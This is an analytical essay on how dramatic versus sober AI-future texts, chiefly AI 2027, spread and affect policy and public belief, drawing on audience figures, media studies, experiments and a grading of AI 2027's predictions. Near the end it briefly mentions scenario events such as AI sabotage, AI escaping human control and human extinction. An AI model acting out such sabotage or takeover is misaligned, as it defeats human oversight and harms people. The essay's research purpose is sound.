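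*The Day After Tomorrow*, a 2004 film in which sudden climate change freezes New York, earned more than $500 million worldwide. The US Senate voted on versions of a bill to limit greenhouse gases before and after the film came out. The bill got 43 votes in October 2003 and 38 in June 2005. Both the bill and the Senate's membership had changed, so the film may not have reduced support, but it clearly didn't win the bill a majority. President George W. Bush had already rejected the main climate treaty, and the film's instant ice age was so implausible that scientists who shared its concern about climate change had to begin by correcting it.

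### What the successes have in common

The president was receptive in all three famous cases. Reagan loved films and hated nuclear weapons, and Clinton read thrillers and already worried about terrorism. Each story also reached the president more or less directly, from ABC, a family friend or a biologist at a retreat. A large public audience mattered much less. *The Day After* had by far the most viewers of the three, but the evidence that it changed policy is the weakest.

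It also helped if someone in the government had a plan ready. The NSA could supply a draft directive within weeks, and Clinton could expand existing programs. But a story that frightens a leader doesn't determine which remedy he chooses. The freeze campaigners had a plan too, but the administration opposed it, and Reagan's officials linked the film to their own policy.

Experts' ability to confirm the danger may have mattered most. Vessey took a week to find out that outsiders could break into military computers. Officials could not get a similar answer about whether a superintelligence would escape human control, because researchers disagree and nobody can test it. They can confirm narrower claims, such as whether an AI agent has broken into a company's network. If these cases are a guide, a scenario about AI-enabled hacking is more likely to lead to an order than *AI 2027* or the clip from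 *The Matrix* that a congressman showed in 2025.

But this list of conditions is unreliable because it comes almost entirely from successes. To test it, a historian would also need stories that reached a receptive leader, described a real danger and still led to nothing, and few people record those. By Weinberg's account, the Reagans watched a film every Friday and Saturday night they spent at Camp David, which would come to several hundred over eight years. Most accounts of Reagan's policies mention only two or three of those films.

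With so many stories, coincidence alone could make a few seem to have changed policy. Suppose that 20 alarming stories each impress a president, and that the government has a 15% chance of adopting a notable new policy in each story's field within the next year or two, regardless of what the president watched. On average, three of the 20 stories will be followed by a policy they seem to have caused.

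The people who tell these stories also have reasons to prefer the successes. Screenwriters like to hear that they made the world safer, and a film that changed policy gives an author a more interesting opening than a routine revision of a 1977 order. Overpeck mentions more than a dozen other films and television dramas with nuclear themes. One of them, *Testament*, shows the people of a small California town slowly dying of radiation. It reached American theaters within weeks of *The Day After*, but hardly anyone credits it with helping to bring about a treaty.

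## Do dramatic AI scenarios reach more people than sober forecasts?

The texts about AI's future with the largest known audiences are dramatic ones. Shumer's essay and Coxon's first resignation post each had at least 85 million views on X, while the launch post for a leading expert survey had 87,000. But the first two were among the most famous posts of 2026, and the survey's post came from an account with a few thousand followers. Most sober forecasts have no public audience figure. When the same newsletter published both a dramatic and a sober text, the sober one sometimes did better.

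### What the sober forecasters publish

The best-known sober text is "AI as Normal Technology", an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to change society profoundly but gradually. In their view, progress has to pass through four stages before it matters much: companies build a model, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organizations and laws adapt. A more capable model, they argue, does little to speed up the later stages. As an example, they wrote in their newsletter of the same name in September 2025 that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day.

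*International AI Safety Report 2026* is a sober review, for governments, of the evidence on AI's abilities and risks. Over 100 experts contributed to it, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The size of its audience is unknown, but someone cited the report series in the House of Lords the week this edition came out.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of 339 experts. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the vast majority of the forecasts fell far short of company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. About half of the variation in the answers came from disagreement among the experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty, which is useful to know but hard to turn into a headline.

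Epoch AI, a research group, analyzed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI's progress during 2025. Their median forecast for the best score on a very hard mathematics test was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. They were much less accurate about revenue, expecting a combined annualized $16 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI when the true figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

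Metaculus, a forecasting website, combines volunteers' predictions on questions such as when AGI will arrive. Like the two surveys, it reports how many people made a forecast, which doesn't measure how many people read the results.

One of the Centre for Future Generations' five AI scenarios, "Plateau", has an undramatic premise. Companies run out of good training data, larger models stop improving much, and progress stalls by late 2026. In reality, progress sped up that year. The Centre gave each scenario two endings. In one ending to "Plateau", cheap and modest AI tools spread while society has time to adapt. In the other, more dramatic ending, people strip the safeguards from a freely available model, and hackers use it to overwhelm shops and local governments.

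### The figures side by side

The table gives each measure its own column and shows the date of each count in parentheses. The likes for "AI as Normal Technology" come from the AI as Normal Technology archive. The likes for *AI 2040*, a sequel to *AI 2027*, come from its launch post (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). A newsletter directory lists the other two posts from the AI Futures Project. The expert panel's figures are less reliable because they come from unofficial copies of the Forecasting Research Institute's X profile and of its post *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

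| Text | Tone | Website users or readers | Views on X | Views on YouTube | Likes on Substack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* (April 2025) | Dramatic | about 5 million (end of 2025) | | over 10 million for one video (March 2026) | |
| "What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?" (January 2026) | Dramatic | | | | 71 (mid-2026) |
| Shumer's essay (February 2026) | Dramatic | | 85 million (February 2026) | | |
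| Citrini's memo (February 2026) | Dramatic | | | | |
| Coxon's first resignation post (September 2026) | Dramatic | | 169 million (September 2026) | | |
| Altman's "The Gentle Singularity" (June 2025) | Hopeful | nearly 600,000 (April 2026) | | | |
| *AI 2040* (July 2026) | Hopeful | | | | 200 (August 2026 or later) |
| "AI as Normal Technology" (April 2025) | Sober | | | | 565 (April 2026) |
| Centre for Future Generations' scenarios (2025) | Mixed | | | | |
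| Expert panel, launch (November 2025) | Sober | | 87,000 (undated) | | |
| AI Futures Project's forecasting model (December 2025) | Sober | | | | 178 (mid-2026) |
| Epoch AI's survey analysis (2026) | Sober | | | | |
| *International AI Safety Report* (February 2026) | Sober | | | | |
| Expert panel, new results (June 2026) | Sober | | | | 27 (undated) |

Cells are blank where no public figure is known. The gap is widest on X, where Shumer's essay had roughly 1,000 times as many views as the expert panel's launch. The Forecasting Research Institute had only 3,522 followers in the unofficial copy, so the launch's 87,000 views came to about 25 per follower.

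In the Substack column, however, the sober essay has more likes than any other text. Narayanan and Kapoor also have a larger following than the AI Futures Project. Sidestack's *AI as Normal Technology*, a directory entry from June 2026, lists 78,000 free subscribers for their newsletter, while Kokotajlo's newsletter for the AI Futures Project had over 29,000 in November. On these figures, the essay and the launch post for *AI 2040* each had about seven likes per 1,000 subscribers. The match is partly luck, because the essay had been out for a year and the launch post perhaps for only a month, and neither subscriber count dates from the day of publication. But it shows that one text can get more likes than another because its authors started with more subscribers.

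### A sequel with a hopeful course

The AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040: Plan A* on July 9, 2026, after about a year of work. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They move nearly all AI chips to data centers that both can inspect, and companies make their research public. In the mid-2030s, governments hold AI at about the level of the best human experts while that AI works on making its successors safe. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The team calls the scenario "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction", though it predicts what would follow if governments adopted the plan.

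This comparison is the closest thing to a test of whether a hopeful scenario attracts fewer readers, since the team and the format were largely the same. The result is unknown because no visitor count for the *AI 2040* website is public. The launch post had 53 comments and 200 likes, not many more than the 178 likes that the team's technical post about its forecasting model had received on the same newsletter by the middle of the year.

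A visitor count would not settle the question anyway, because much else had changed since April 2025:

- **Fame.** By the time of the sequel, Kokotajlo had a newsletter with thousands of subscribers and a scenario that a vice president said he had read. This should have helped *AI 2040*.
- **Novelty.** Readers had already seen a scenario from this team, with the same kind of website and the same assumption that superintelligence is near.
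- **Authorship.** Scott Alexander wrote less of the sequel and was not a named co-author, partly so that he could discuss it more freely. He still promoted it at length in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).
- **Timing.** The release date slipped and then moved forward again, and the scenario happened to come out the week after America's 250th birthday. Public debate about AI was also much more crowded than in 2025.
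- **Promotion.** The team gave Axios a first look, much as it had briefed a *New York Times* columnist in 2025, and 80,000 Hours interviewed Kokotajlo. Fans also made an unofficial visual novel.

*AI 2040* is also dramatic. It begins with the world on a path to catastrophe, and its introduction warns that the present race "could easily get us all killed". The good news is extreme too. An annual payment to every American citizen rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought the scenario would probably have spread better if it had described less economic growth, but he defended the authors for describing what they actually expected.

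Alexander said the team moved its discussion of how to auction off galaxies out of the main text because it might put off policymakers in Washington. A commenter on the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* still found the piece too "out there" for ordinary politicians. Another guessed that politicians' staff would read it, and that Senator Sanders would have been less likely to interview Kokotajlo if Kokotajlo had never written *AI 2027*. If so, a scenario could achieve its authors' aims even with modest reach. Kokotajlo told Axios that recommending a good plan was worthwhile even if the audience was "probably not going to listen".

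The title also involved a trade-off between reach and accuracy. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had critiqued drafts, recommended removing every date so that people would not fixate on 2040. Mowshowitz replied that critics would then have mocked the authors for giving no dates. He expected that most people who discussed the plan would not read it and would reduce it to a few key sentences, whatever the authors did.

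### Sober work that spread widely

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is the strongest counterexample to the idea that only dramatic scenarios reach many people. They wrote that its impact "caught us off guard" and that it quickly became the most influential work either of them had done. They renamed their newsletter after it and began expanding it into a book. In the month before September 9, 2025, three opinion articles in the *New York Times* discussed the essay in depth. *The Economist*, *The New Yorker* and *MIT Technology Review* also covered it. Eight months later, *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) opened with it.

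The two authors give much of the credit to timing. Their essay came out two weeks after *AI 2027*, on a date set by a symposium. The dramatic scenario helped the essay find an audience, because journalists now had two opposite views of the future to compare. The magazine Prospect did this in *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025). The article is about the sober essay, but it opens with the remark that bold claims are the best way to attract attention in technology, with *AI 2027* as the example.

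The essay had a second piece of luck in August 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users and interest in the essay surged. Narayanan and Kapoor found this strange. They had argued that AI's effects would be slow even if the technology improved quickly, so a weak new model wasn't evidence for their view. Readers seem to have shared the essay partly because they thought it predicted that AI would stop improving, which it doesn't.

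The title of *AI as Normal Technology* helped in a similar way. Its authors wrote that they would ideally have called it "AI as Technology", because some readers took "normal" to mean boring or predictable. They kept the word to contrast their view with the belief that AI is exceptional. Like the *AI 2027* team with its choice of year, they accepted some misunderstanding in exchange for a title that made their position clear.

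*AI is not normal technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be part of the reason, since reassurance also appeals to emotion. But Narayanan and Kapoor report that people in charge of AI strategy at companies valued the essay because it supported their own experience. They had seen how slowly their organizations adopted AI, but had begun to doubt themselves because of the hype.

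METR's chart of the length of tasks that AI can complete also spread widely, without a story attached. Kokotajlo and Lifland use it to set the dates in their forecasts, and in June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published its panel's predictions of where the line would go next. The chart's total audience is unknown. Some of its appeal may still come from drama, because anyone can extend the steep line and imagine what AI could do if the trend continued.

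Skeptical findings can be startling too. In August 2025, a report from MIT's Project NANDA made headlines by stating that 95% of organizations were getting no return from generative AI. The report described the present rather than forecasting the future, and its 95% figure was much more surprising than the numbers in most forecasts. The coverage it received suggests that surprise can also help skeptics gain attention, which is different from readers preferring catastrophe.

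### Dramatic work that did not spread

Dramatic texts that failed to spread are harder to find, because nobody keeps a list of them. One example is "What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?", which the AI Futures Project published in January 2026. The scenario has several leading American companies, while the same organization's *AI 2027* has one. Both went to the same subscribers, but the newer scenario had 71 likes by the middle of 2026. Of the organization's more sober posts, the technical description of its forecasting model, published weeks before the newer scenario, had 178 likes, and a comparison of the team's 2025 forecasts with events had 30. One sober post was therefore more popular than the dramatic one and the other was less popular, but three posts are too few to show a pattern.

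The January note from Unicus, which made a forecast like Citrini's, and Mrinank Sharma's resignation letter are two more examples, although the letter's roughly 1 million views would be a very high number for a survey.

View counts from an unofficial copy of the Forecasting Research Institute's posts on X allow a comparison within a single account. A post about a finding that AI could make a human-caused epidemic two to five times as likely had 37,000 views. A post about experts' estimate of a 5% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 had 14,000. The most viewed post in the copy, with 229,000 views, was about how well language models make forecasts. It was a reply, and an announcement from the same day with much the same subject and tone had only 44,000 views. A large account may have shared the reply and not the announcement. Such luck can easily outweigh a moderate effect of tone.

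### What else explains the gap?

The number of existing followers explains much of the difference between ordinary posts, but not the largest audiences. Coxon, who had apparently never posted on X before, relied on journalists, campaigners and colleagues to spread his warning. Its drama may have helped by making these people want to pass it on. But a dramatic subject did not make every post popular. One post by the head of the 80,000 Hours video project about its *AI 2027* film had 34,000 views, fewer than the expert panel's launch.

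Money doesn't explain the gap either, since the second 80,000 Hours video cost slightly more than the first but got less than a third as many views. Both had alarming subjects, so views can differ threefold even when budget and drama are similar. If a dramatic text does three times as well as a sober one, the drama may therefore not be the reason.

Distributors' preferences probably matter more than either. 80,000 Hours chooses its subjects by looking for "stories we can attach important technical points to, rather than pure explainers". A survey of 339 experts would be hard to use that way, however important its results. The sober essay did about as well as *AI 2027* with newspaper columnists, who are used to working with arguments, but no known video has brought it an audience like Floyd's. A plot seems to help most with channels that need scenes and characters, and those channels have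 some of the largest audiences.

Drama seems to raise the maximum audience a text can reach, since no sober text is known to have come near the totals of Shumer, Coxon or the *AI 2027* video. There is little sign that drama makes much difference to the audience of a typical text. Even the effect on the maximum is uncertain, because the number of people who have read or heard about "AI as Normal Technology" is unknown.

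### How could researchers isolate the effect?

The simplest improvement would be for researchers to choose a set of publishers in advance and record every AI forecast and scenario they released over a year, instead of starting from famous cases. Raters who did not know how popular the texts were would score how dramatic each one was. The publishers would supply the same measure of reach for every text, such as unique visitors after 90 days, along with its budget, launch date and promotion. Comparing texts from the same publisher would remove most of the influence of followers and reputation. But publishers may promote the texts they expect to do well, so some doubt would remain about whether drama caused any difference in reach.

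An experiment could remove it. One author would write a forecast that gives, say, a 20% chance of a catastrophe and an 80% chance of gradual change, and then prepare four versions:

| | Told as a story | Written as an analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly about the catastrophe | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| Mostly about gradual change | Version 3 | Version 4 |

All four versions would state the same probabilities and have the same length, design and author. *AI 2027* combines a frightening subject with a plot, and comparing the versions would separate the effects of the two. A large newsletter would send each subscriber one version at random, with a personal link, so researchers could count how many people shared the text and how many new readers each of them brought in.

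The experiment would need a long mailing list, because few people share anything. Suppose that 1% of recipients would share the dullest version and that drama raises this to 1.2%, an increase of a fifth. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs about

7.84 × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.012 × 0.988) / (0.012 − 0.01)² ≈ 43,000 people.

Four groups would need about 170,000 addresses, nearly six times as many as are on the AI Futures Project's list but only a third of the 500,000 that 80,000 Hours can reach. Comparing the share of people who pass a text on also works better than comparing total views, because one post that spreads widely by luck can decide which group has the higher total.

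The newsletter experiment would still leave out the podcasters, editors and video producers who provide most large audiences. Researchers could pitch them the same sober and dramatic versions at random and record which ones they accepted. If outlets accepted 5% of the sober pitches and 10% of the dramatic ones, detecting the difference would take about 430 pitches of each kind. Few countries have that many outlets that regularly cover AI, so researchers would probably have to repeat the experiment with new forecasts over several years, as interest in AI rose and fell.

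## How does circulation change what readers see and believe?

People form their picture of AI's future from the texts that reach them. If dramatic texts get larger audiences, what people read will be more dramatic on average than what is written, and a short formula gives the size of the difference. Several research groups have run experiments to test whether this also changes what people believe.

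### What authors write and what people read

Suppose that a share *p* of all texts about AI's future is dramatic, and that each dramatic text gets *r* times the audience of a sober one. The dramatic share of everything people read is then

*pr* / (*pr* + 1 − *p*).

If 20 of 100 texts are dramatic and *r* is 30, each dramatic text has 30 times as many readers as each sober one. With 1,000 readers per sober text, the 80 sober texts are read 80,000 times in total and the 20 dramatic ones 600,000 times. Dramatic texts then make up 20% of the texts but 88% of what people read.

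These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured *p* or *r* for AI scenarios. The known audiences suggest that *r* is very different on X and on Substack. The table shows the dramatic share of reading under different assumptions.

| Dramatic share of texts (*p*) | *r* = 1 | *r* = 4 | *r* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 17% | 61% |
| 20% | 20% | 50% | 88% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% | 97% |

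Real audiences are far more unequal than in the example, which assumes that all 20 dramatic texts do equally well. Suppose instead that 19 of them have 1,000 readers each, just like the sober texts, and one has 581,000. The average dramatic text still has 30 times the audience of a sober one, and the dramatic share of reading is still 88%. But a typical dramatic text has no more readers than a sober one, and without the one big success the dramatic share would be 19%.

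*AI 2027* also accounts for 85% of all reading, so most people get their idea of an AI scenario from its details. It has a single leading American company, a Chinese rival and a date in the title. Someone who has read no other scenario may think these details reflect what experts generally expect, when they were one team's choices.

A large *r* can come from the size of an existing audience rather than from readers' taste for drama. ControlAI, the group that briefed members of the House of Lords, got just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and early 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. One video that it paid another YouTuber to make with it got 1.6 million, about 200 times as many. The group was presumably making much the same case in both places, so most of the difference came from the YouTuber's existing audience.

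Readers can also use the formula in reverse to estimate what share of all the texts written are dramatic. If nine in ten of the texts someone sees are dramatic, the odds are 9 to 1. Dividing by an *r* of 30 gives odds of 0.3 to 1, so only about 23% of the texts written would be dramatic. This share isn't the probability of a catastrophe, because authors as a group can be too gloomy or too cheerful.

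### Does catastrophe dominate the news?

Ordinary news coverage has differed greatly from a list of viral posts. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, studied 12,385 articles that reported harms from AI, published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to summarize the harms and sort them into seven categories, and one article could count in several.

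| Type of harm | Share of US articles | Highest share in any country |
|---|---|---|
| Economic, social and environmental | 37.3% | 44.6% (South Africa) |
| Deliberate misuse | 31.1% | 38.6% (Australia) |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2% | 25.9% (Israel) |
| Safety, failures and limitations of AI systems | 20.0% | 21.4% (Israel) |
| Misinformation | 19.5% | 21.9% (Australia) |

The fourth row covers both stories about AI escaping human control and stories about chatbots whose safeguards are easy to break, so stories about loss of control and extinction made up only part of that 20%.

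The part of this category that an outlet covered depended on its politics. Left-leaning American sites tended to write about chatbots' shortcomings, while right-leaning ones tended to write about AI that might wipe out humanity. The right-leaning sites' most common subject overall was misuse, at 43.1% of their articles, and many of their stories about discrimination complained of bias against conservatives. These differences are tentative, because only about 460 of the articles came from outlets rated as clearly right-wing.

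The percentages describe only negative coverage of AI. The researchers could download only 17.5% of the articles they had identified, partly because of paywalls. More importantly, they counted each article once, however many people read it, so their figures are closer to *p*, the share of texts published, than to the share of what people read.

In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) studied AI coverage of every kind. They used software to find groups of words with related meanings in 371,312 newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024 and 1.39 million tweets from verified accounts. They labeled one group "Existential Risk"; it includes "take over", "singularity" and "wipe out". There are dozens of groups, including others about surgery, banking, robot vacuum cleaners and the Hollywood strike. The groups show how varied the discussion was, but not how many people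 read about each subject.

Catastrophe was therefore one theme among many, at least until 2024. Neither collection covers *AI 2027* or the viral posts of 2026, and the balance may have shifted since. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic in the week of Coxon's resignation, as millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of human extinction. It also noted that Americans had long been souring on AI over jobs, power bills and data centers.

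Extinction may be memorable because it is easy to talk about. One expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* praised the "wonderful stories" in books on superintelligence by Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark. The expert added that an easy subject is not necessarily "where the greatest risk lies".

Anthis and colleagues also conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals and warned that a message can lose its point as it spreads. "Superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation" may shrink to "superintelligence is coming", which excites investors and speeds up development. Their example is Sam Altman, who has credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading advocate of stopping AI development, with a critical role in the decision to start OpenAI. They did not measure how often this happens. Strong language can also make people stop listening. One professional said "I switch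 off completely" in response to words like "catastrophic".

### What exposure does to beliefs

Many critics worry that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments that tested this with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Three groups each saw five headlines with short introductions, one group on existential risks, one on immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and one on AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ between groups in content but not in tone.

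The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which participants still thought more likely than catastrophes. In the second experiment, people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and the third and largest experiment found no such drop.

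This is good evidence against the simplest form of the distraction argument. But a legislature has limited time for debate, so it can't take up two issues at once as easily as a person can worry about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, notes that the experiments don't settle whether existential risk draws funding, expertise and regulators' attention away from present harms. The participants also read only a few headlines, whereas someone following the news in September 2026 saw the same warning many times.

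A longer encounter can have a larger effect. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for 13 minutes, discussed objections with Kestin for about 35, and then took questions. Audience members estimated how likely AI was to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 who answered both before and after the event, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

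That jump exaggerates the change, because people chose from broad brackets and the median moved up by one bracket. The mean rose only from about 51% to 57%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. There was also no comparison group, and the audience had chosen to hear a talk with an alarming title.

Newcomers changed their minds more often than experts did. Of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. The newcomers also became much more confident in their answers. If the pattern holds elsewhere, a scenario that reaches a million newcomers will change more minds than its popularity among specialists would suggest.

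The form of a message also affects how much it worries readers. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one story about harm from AI. All the stories increased concern, but those about an identifiable victim increased it more than those about statistics, apparently because readers found them more vivid. This fits the older research on why stories persuade, and it suggests that a scenario with characters raises more concern than a survey even when both reach the same number of people.

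Feeling closer to a danger does not always change what people want done about it. In *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), people used AI to write stories about their own lives under different policies on science funding and on protecting satellites from hackers. Writing the stories made both risks feel closer than reading a short standard description did, by a little over a third of a standard deviation in each case. The effect on policy views was over half a standard deviation for satellites but only 0.16 standard deviations for science funding.

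Predicted dates for the arrival of advanced AI seem to have little effect on readers' views. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment by Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, who showed people forecasts that placed the arrival of "transformative AI" anywhere from 2026 to 2060. The early dates made them slightly more worried but did not significantly change their views on government safety nets. The long public argument over whether AGI would come in 2027 or 2034 may therefore have mattered less to ordinary readers than to those who took part in it.

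### From concern to action

Extinction warnings have been better at raising concern than at getting people to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur, describes a randomized trial that Social Change Lab, a British research group, ran in March 2026. The group wanted to learn why concern about AI so rarely turns into activism, as it explained in Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. In the trial, 3,467 British adults read about various harms and then reported how willing they were to act. Environmental harms were the most effective theme. On an index that set their score at 100, job losses scored 58 and extinction came last with 14. Over a quarter of participants signed a real petition for regulation.

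An earlier American test also found extinction to be the weakest theme, but its results differed on what works best, with jobs near the top.

Polls give little sign that the public had absorbed the extinction scenario before Coxon's posts. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked people to name the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next century, without suggesting any. It estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear weapons and similar arms. Polls that mention AI extinction in the question, like the one on the 2023 extinction statement, find far more concern. Still, PsyPost's *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* reports that extreme pessimism was not the norm in a representative American sample.

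Concern may even have fallen while campaigners got louder. The essay on extinction cites Seismic Foundation surveys of more than 10,000 people in five countries, in which worry about losing control of AI dropped from 67% to 36% in two years. A drop this steep may partly reflect differences between the surveys, but we would expect a rise if alarming messages steadily made people more worried.

Computing's *UK public gripped by fear over AI's impact on jobs* reports a 2026 poll by King's College London in which most Britons expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates. The article attributes this expectation to "the AI doom narrative". The poll can't show that, because the expectation could also come from hearing about layoffs or using AI at work.

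### Unwarranted panic or overdue attention?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes a newsletter called AI Panic, is one of the most persistent critics of how the media cover these warnings. In Techdirt's *2024*, she wrote that doomsday scenarios had bombarded the public after ChatGPT came out and that the panic peaked, then provoked a backlash. She used the European Union's AI Act and a California safety bill, which the governor vetoed, as cautionary tales. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she argued that the rationalist and effective altruist communities had shaped the debate and that reporters should say so.

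Weiss-Blatt (2026) also accuses the media of false balance. In *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*, she objects that a documentary put the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li on the same footing as Yudkowsky, whom she describes as the author of Harry Potter fan fiction. It is fair to question Yudkowsky's credentials, but false balance requires one side to have almost no expert support. For MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk and gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. A catastrophe can fall far short of extinction, and people who study AI risk may be more worried than other experts. Still, the result makes it hard to treat serious concern as a fringe view.

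Other critics point to history. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* calls fear of AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong, such as the prediction in the 1960s and 1970s that population growth would cause mass famine. But the list includes only failed predictions, and it would support a different conclusion if it included the ozone layer, where the warning was correct and governments acted on it.

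The AI researcher Andrew Ng makes a stronger argument, that false alarms can lead to deaths. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he blames exaggerated fear of nuclear power for millions of early deaths caused by air pollution from the fuels used instead. He thinks overblown fear of AI could similarly deprive people of its benefits. This is a good reason to require evidence before restricting a technology, but it doesn't show that the fear of AI is overblown.

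Campaigners reply that the public had been paying too little attention. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that there was a "massive awareness gap". *Big bang, low bar* disputed a *Nature* editorial that had urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and focus on present risks. An unlikely danger can still deserve attention if the harm would be large enough, which is why people buy fire insurance. Axios compared AI to flying, arguing that nobody would board a plane if the manufacturer's head of safety put the odds of disaster at one in ten. But the same article warned that a researcher's "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. A safety engineer's figure would normally be based on test data, which nobody has for superintelligence.

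The evidence poses a problem for both critics and campaigners. Weiss-Blatt titled one newsletter item "The Public Isn’t Concerned or Mobilized by AI Doomsday Warnings", according to Reletter's *AI PANIC*, and Ng agrees that the extinction argument largely failed. If they are right, amplification did not cause a mass panic, and their complaint applies better to journalists and lawmakers than to the public. Campaigners, meanwhile, cannot treat a huge audience as confirmation of their claims, because, as Lichtenberg noted, cascades of belief often start when an early post becomes visible by chance.

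The attention a warning gets is only loosely related to its weight, as two warnings from 2026 show. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, asked the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg judged that their letter drew a less immediate and less bipartisan political response than Coxon did in September. Coxon's evidence was no better than theirs, so the greater alarm in September does not show that the danger had grown by the same amount.

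### Does dramatic mean wrong?

Calling the alarm unwarranted implies that the scenarios behind it are mistaken. *AI 2027* can be partly tested because it makes many predictions for particular dates. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's account of 2025 with what had happened. For each measurable quantity, they estimated the actual pace of change as a percentage of the scenario's pace, so 100% meant exactly on schedule. The overall result was about 65%. A preliminary update in July, with more data, raised it to about 75%.

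| Prediction for 2025 | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June | October |

Most of the story's descriptive predictions were on schedule. In the story, AI assistants can order a burrito but struggle to attract users, while specialized agents begin to change how programmers work.

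When the scenario came out in April 2025, it had the rise from automated programming to superintelligence starting 21 months later, at the beginning of 2027, and ending after 33 months, at the close of that year. At 65% of the predicted pace, those periods become 21/0.65 ≈ 32 months and 33/0.65 ≈ 51 months, so the rise would run from December 2027 to July 2029. At 75%, it would run from August 2027 to December 2028. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moved their own estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

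The scenario's pace was therefore too fast, but not wildly so. The July figure was closer to that pace than to any forecast that AI would move less than half as fast.

Sober forecasters also made mistakes, some overestimating progress and others underestimating it. Respondents to the survey that Epoch AI analyzed expected a score of 88% on the same programming test by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%. Kestin and Soares point out that AI became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade earlier than forecasters on Metaculus had predicted in 2021.

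The *AI 2027* team graded its own predictions, and the result depends on the method. Averaging over categories of prediction gave between 58% and 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75%. To its credit, the team used the lower result as its headline. An error in a graph it had published also complicated one grade. The length of programming tasks that AI could complete was growing at 104% of the pace in the team's model, but at 66% of the pace on the faulty graph.

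The grades cover the least dramatic part of the story, in which companies sell clumsy assistants and build data centers. The theft of the American model, the sabotage by AI and the deaths of nearly everyone come later, and the speed of progress in 2025 is weak evidence about whether an AI will have goals of its own. The scenario could be right about the pace of progress but wrong about the danger. It is also possible that events will unfold several years later than it predicts and that it is still right that either ending could happen.
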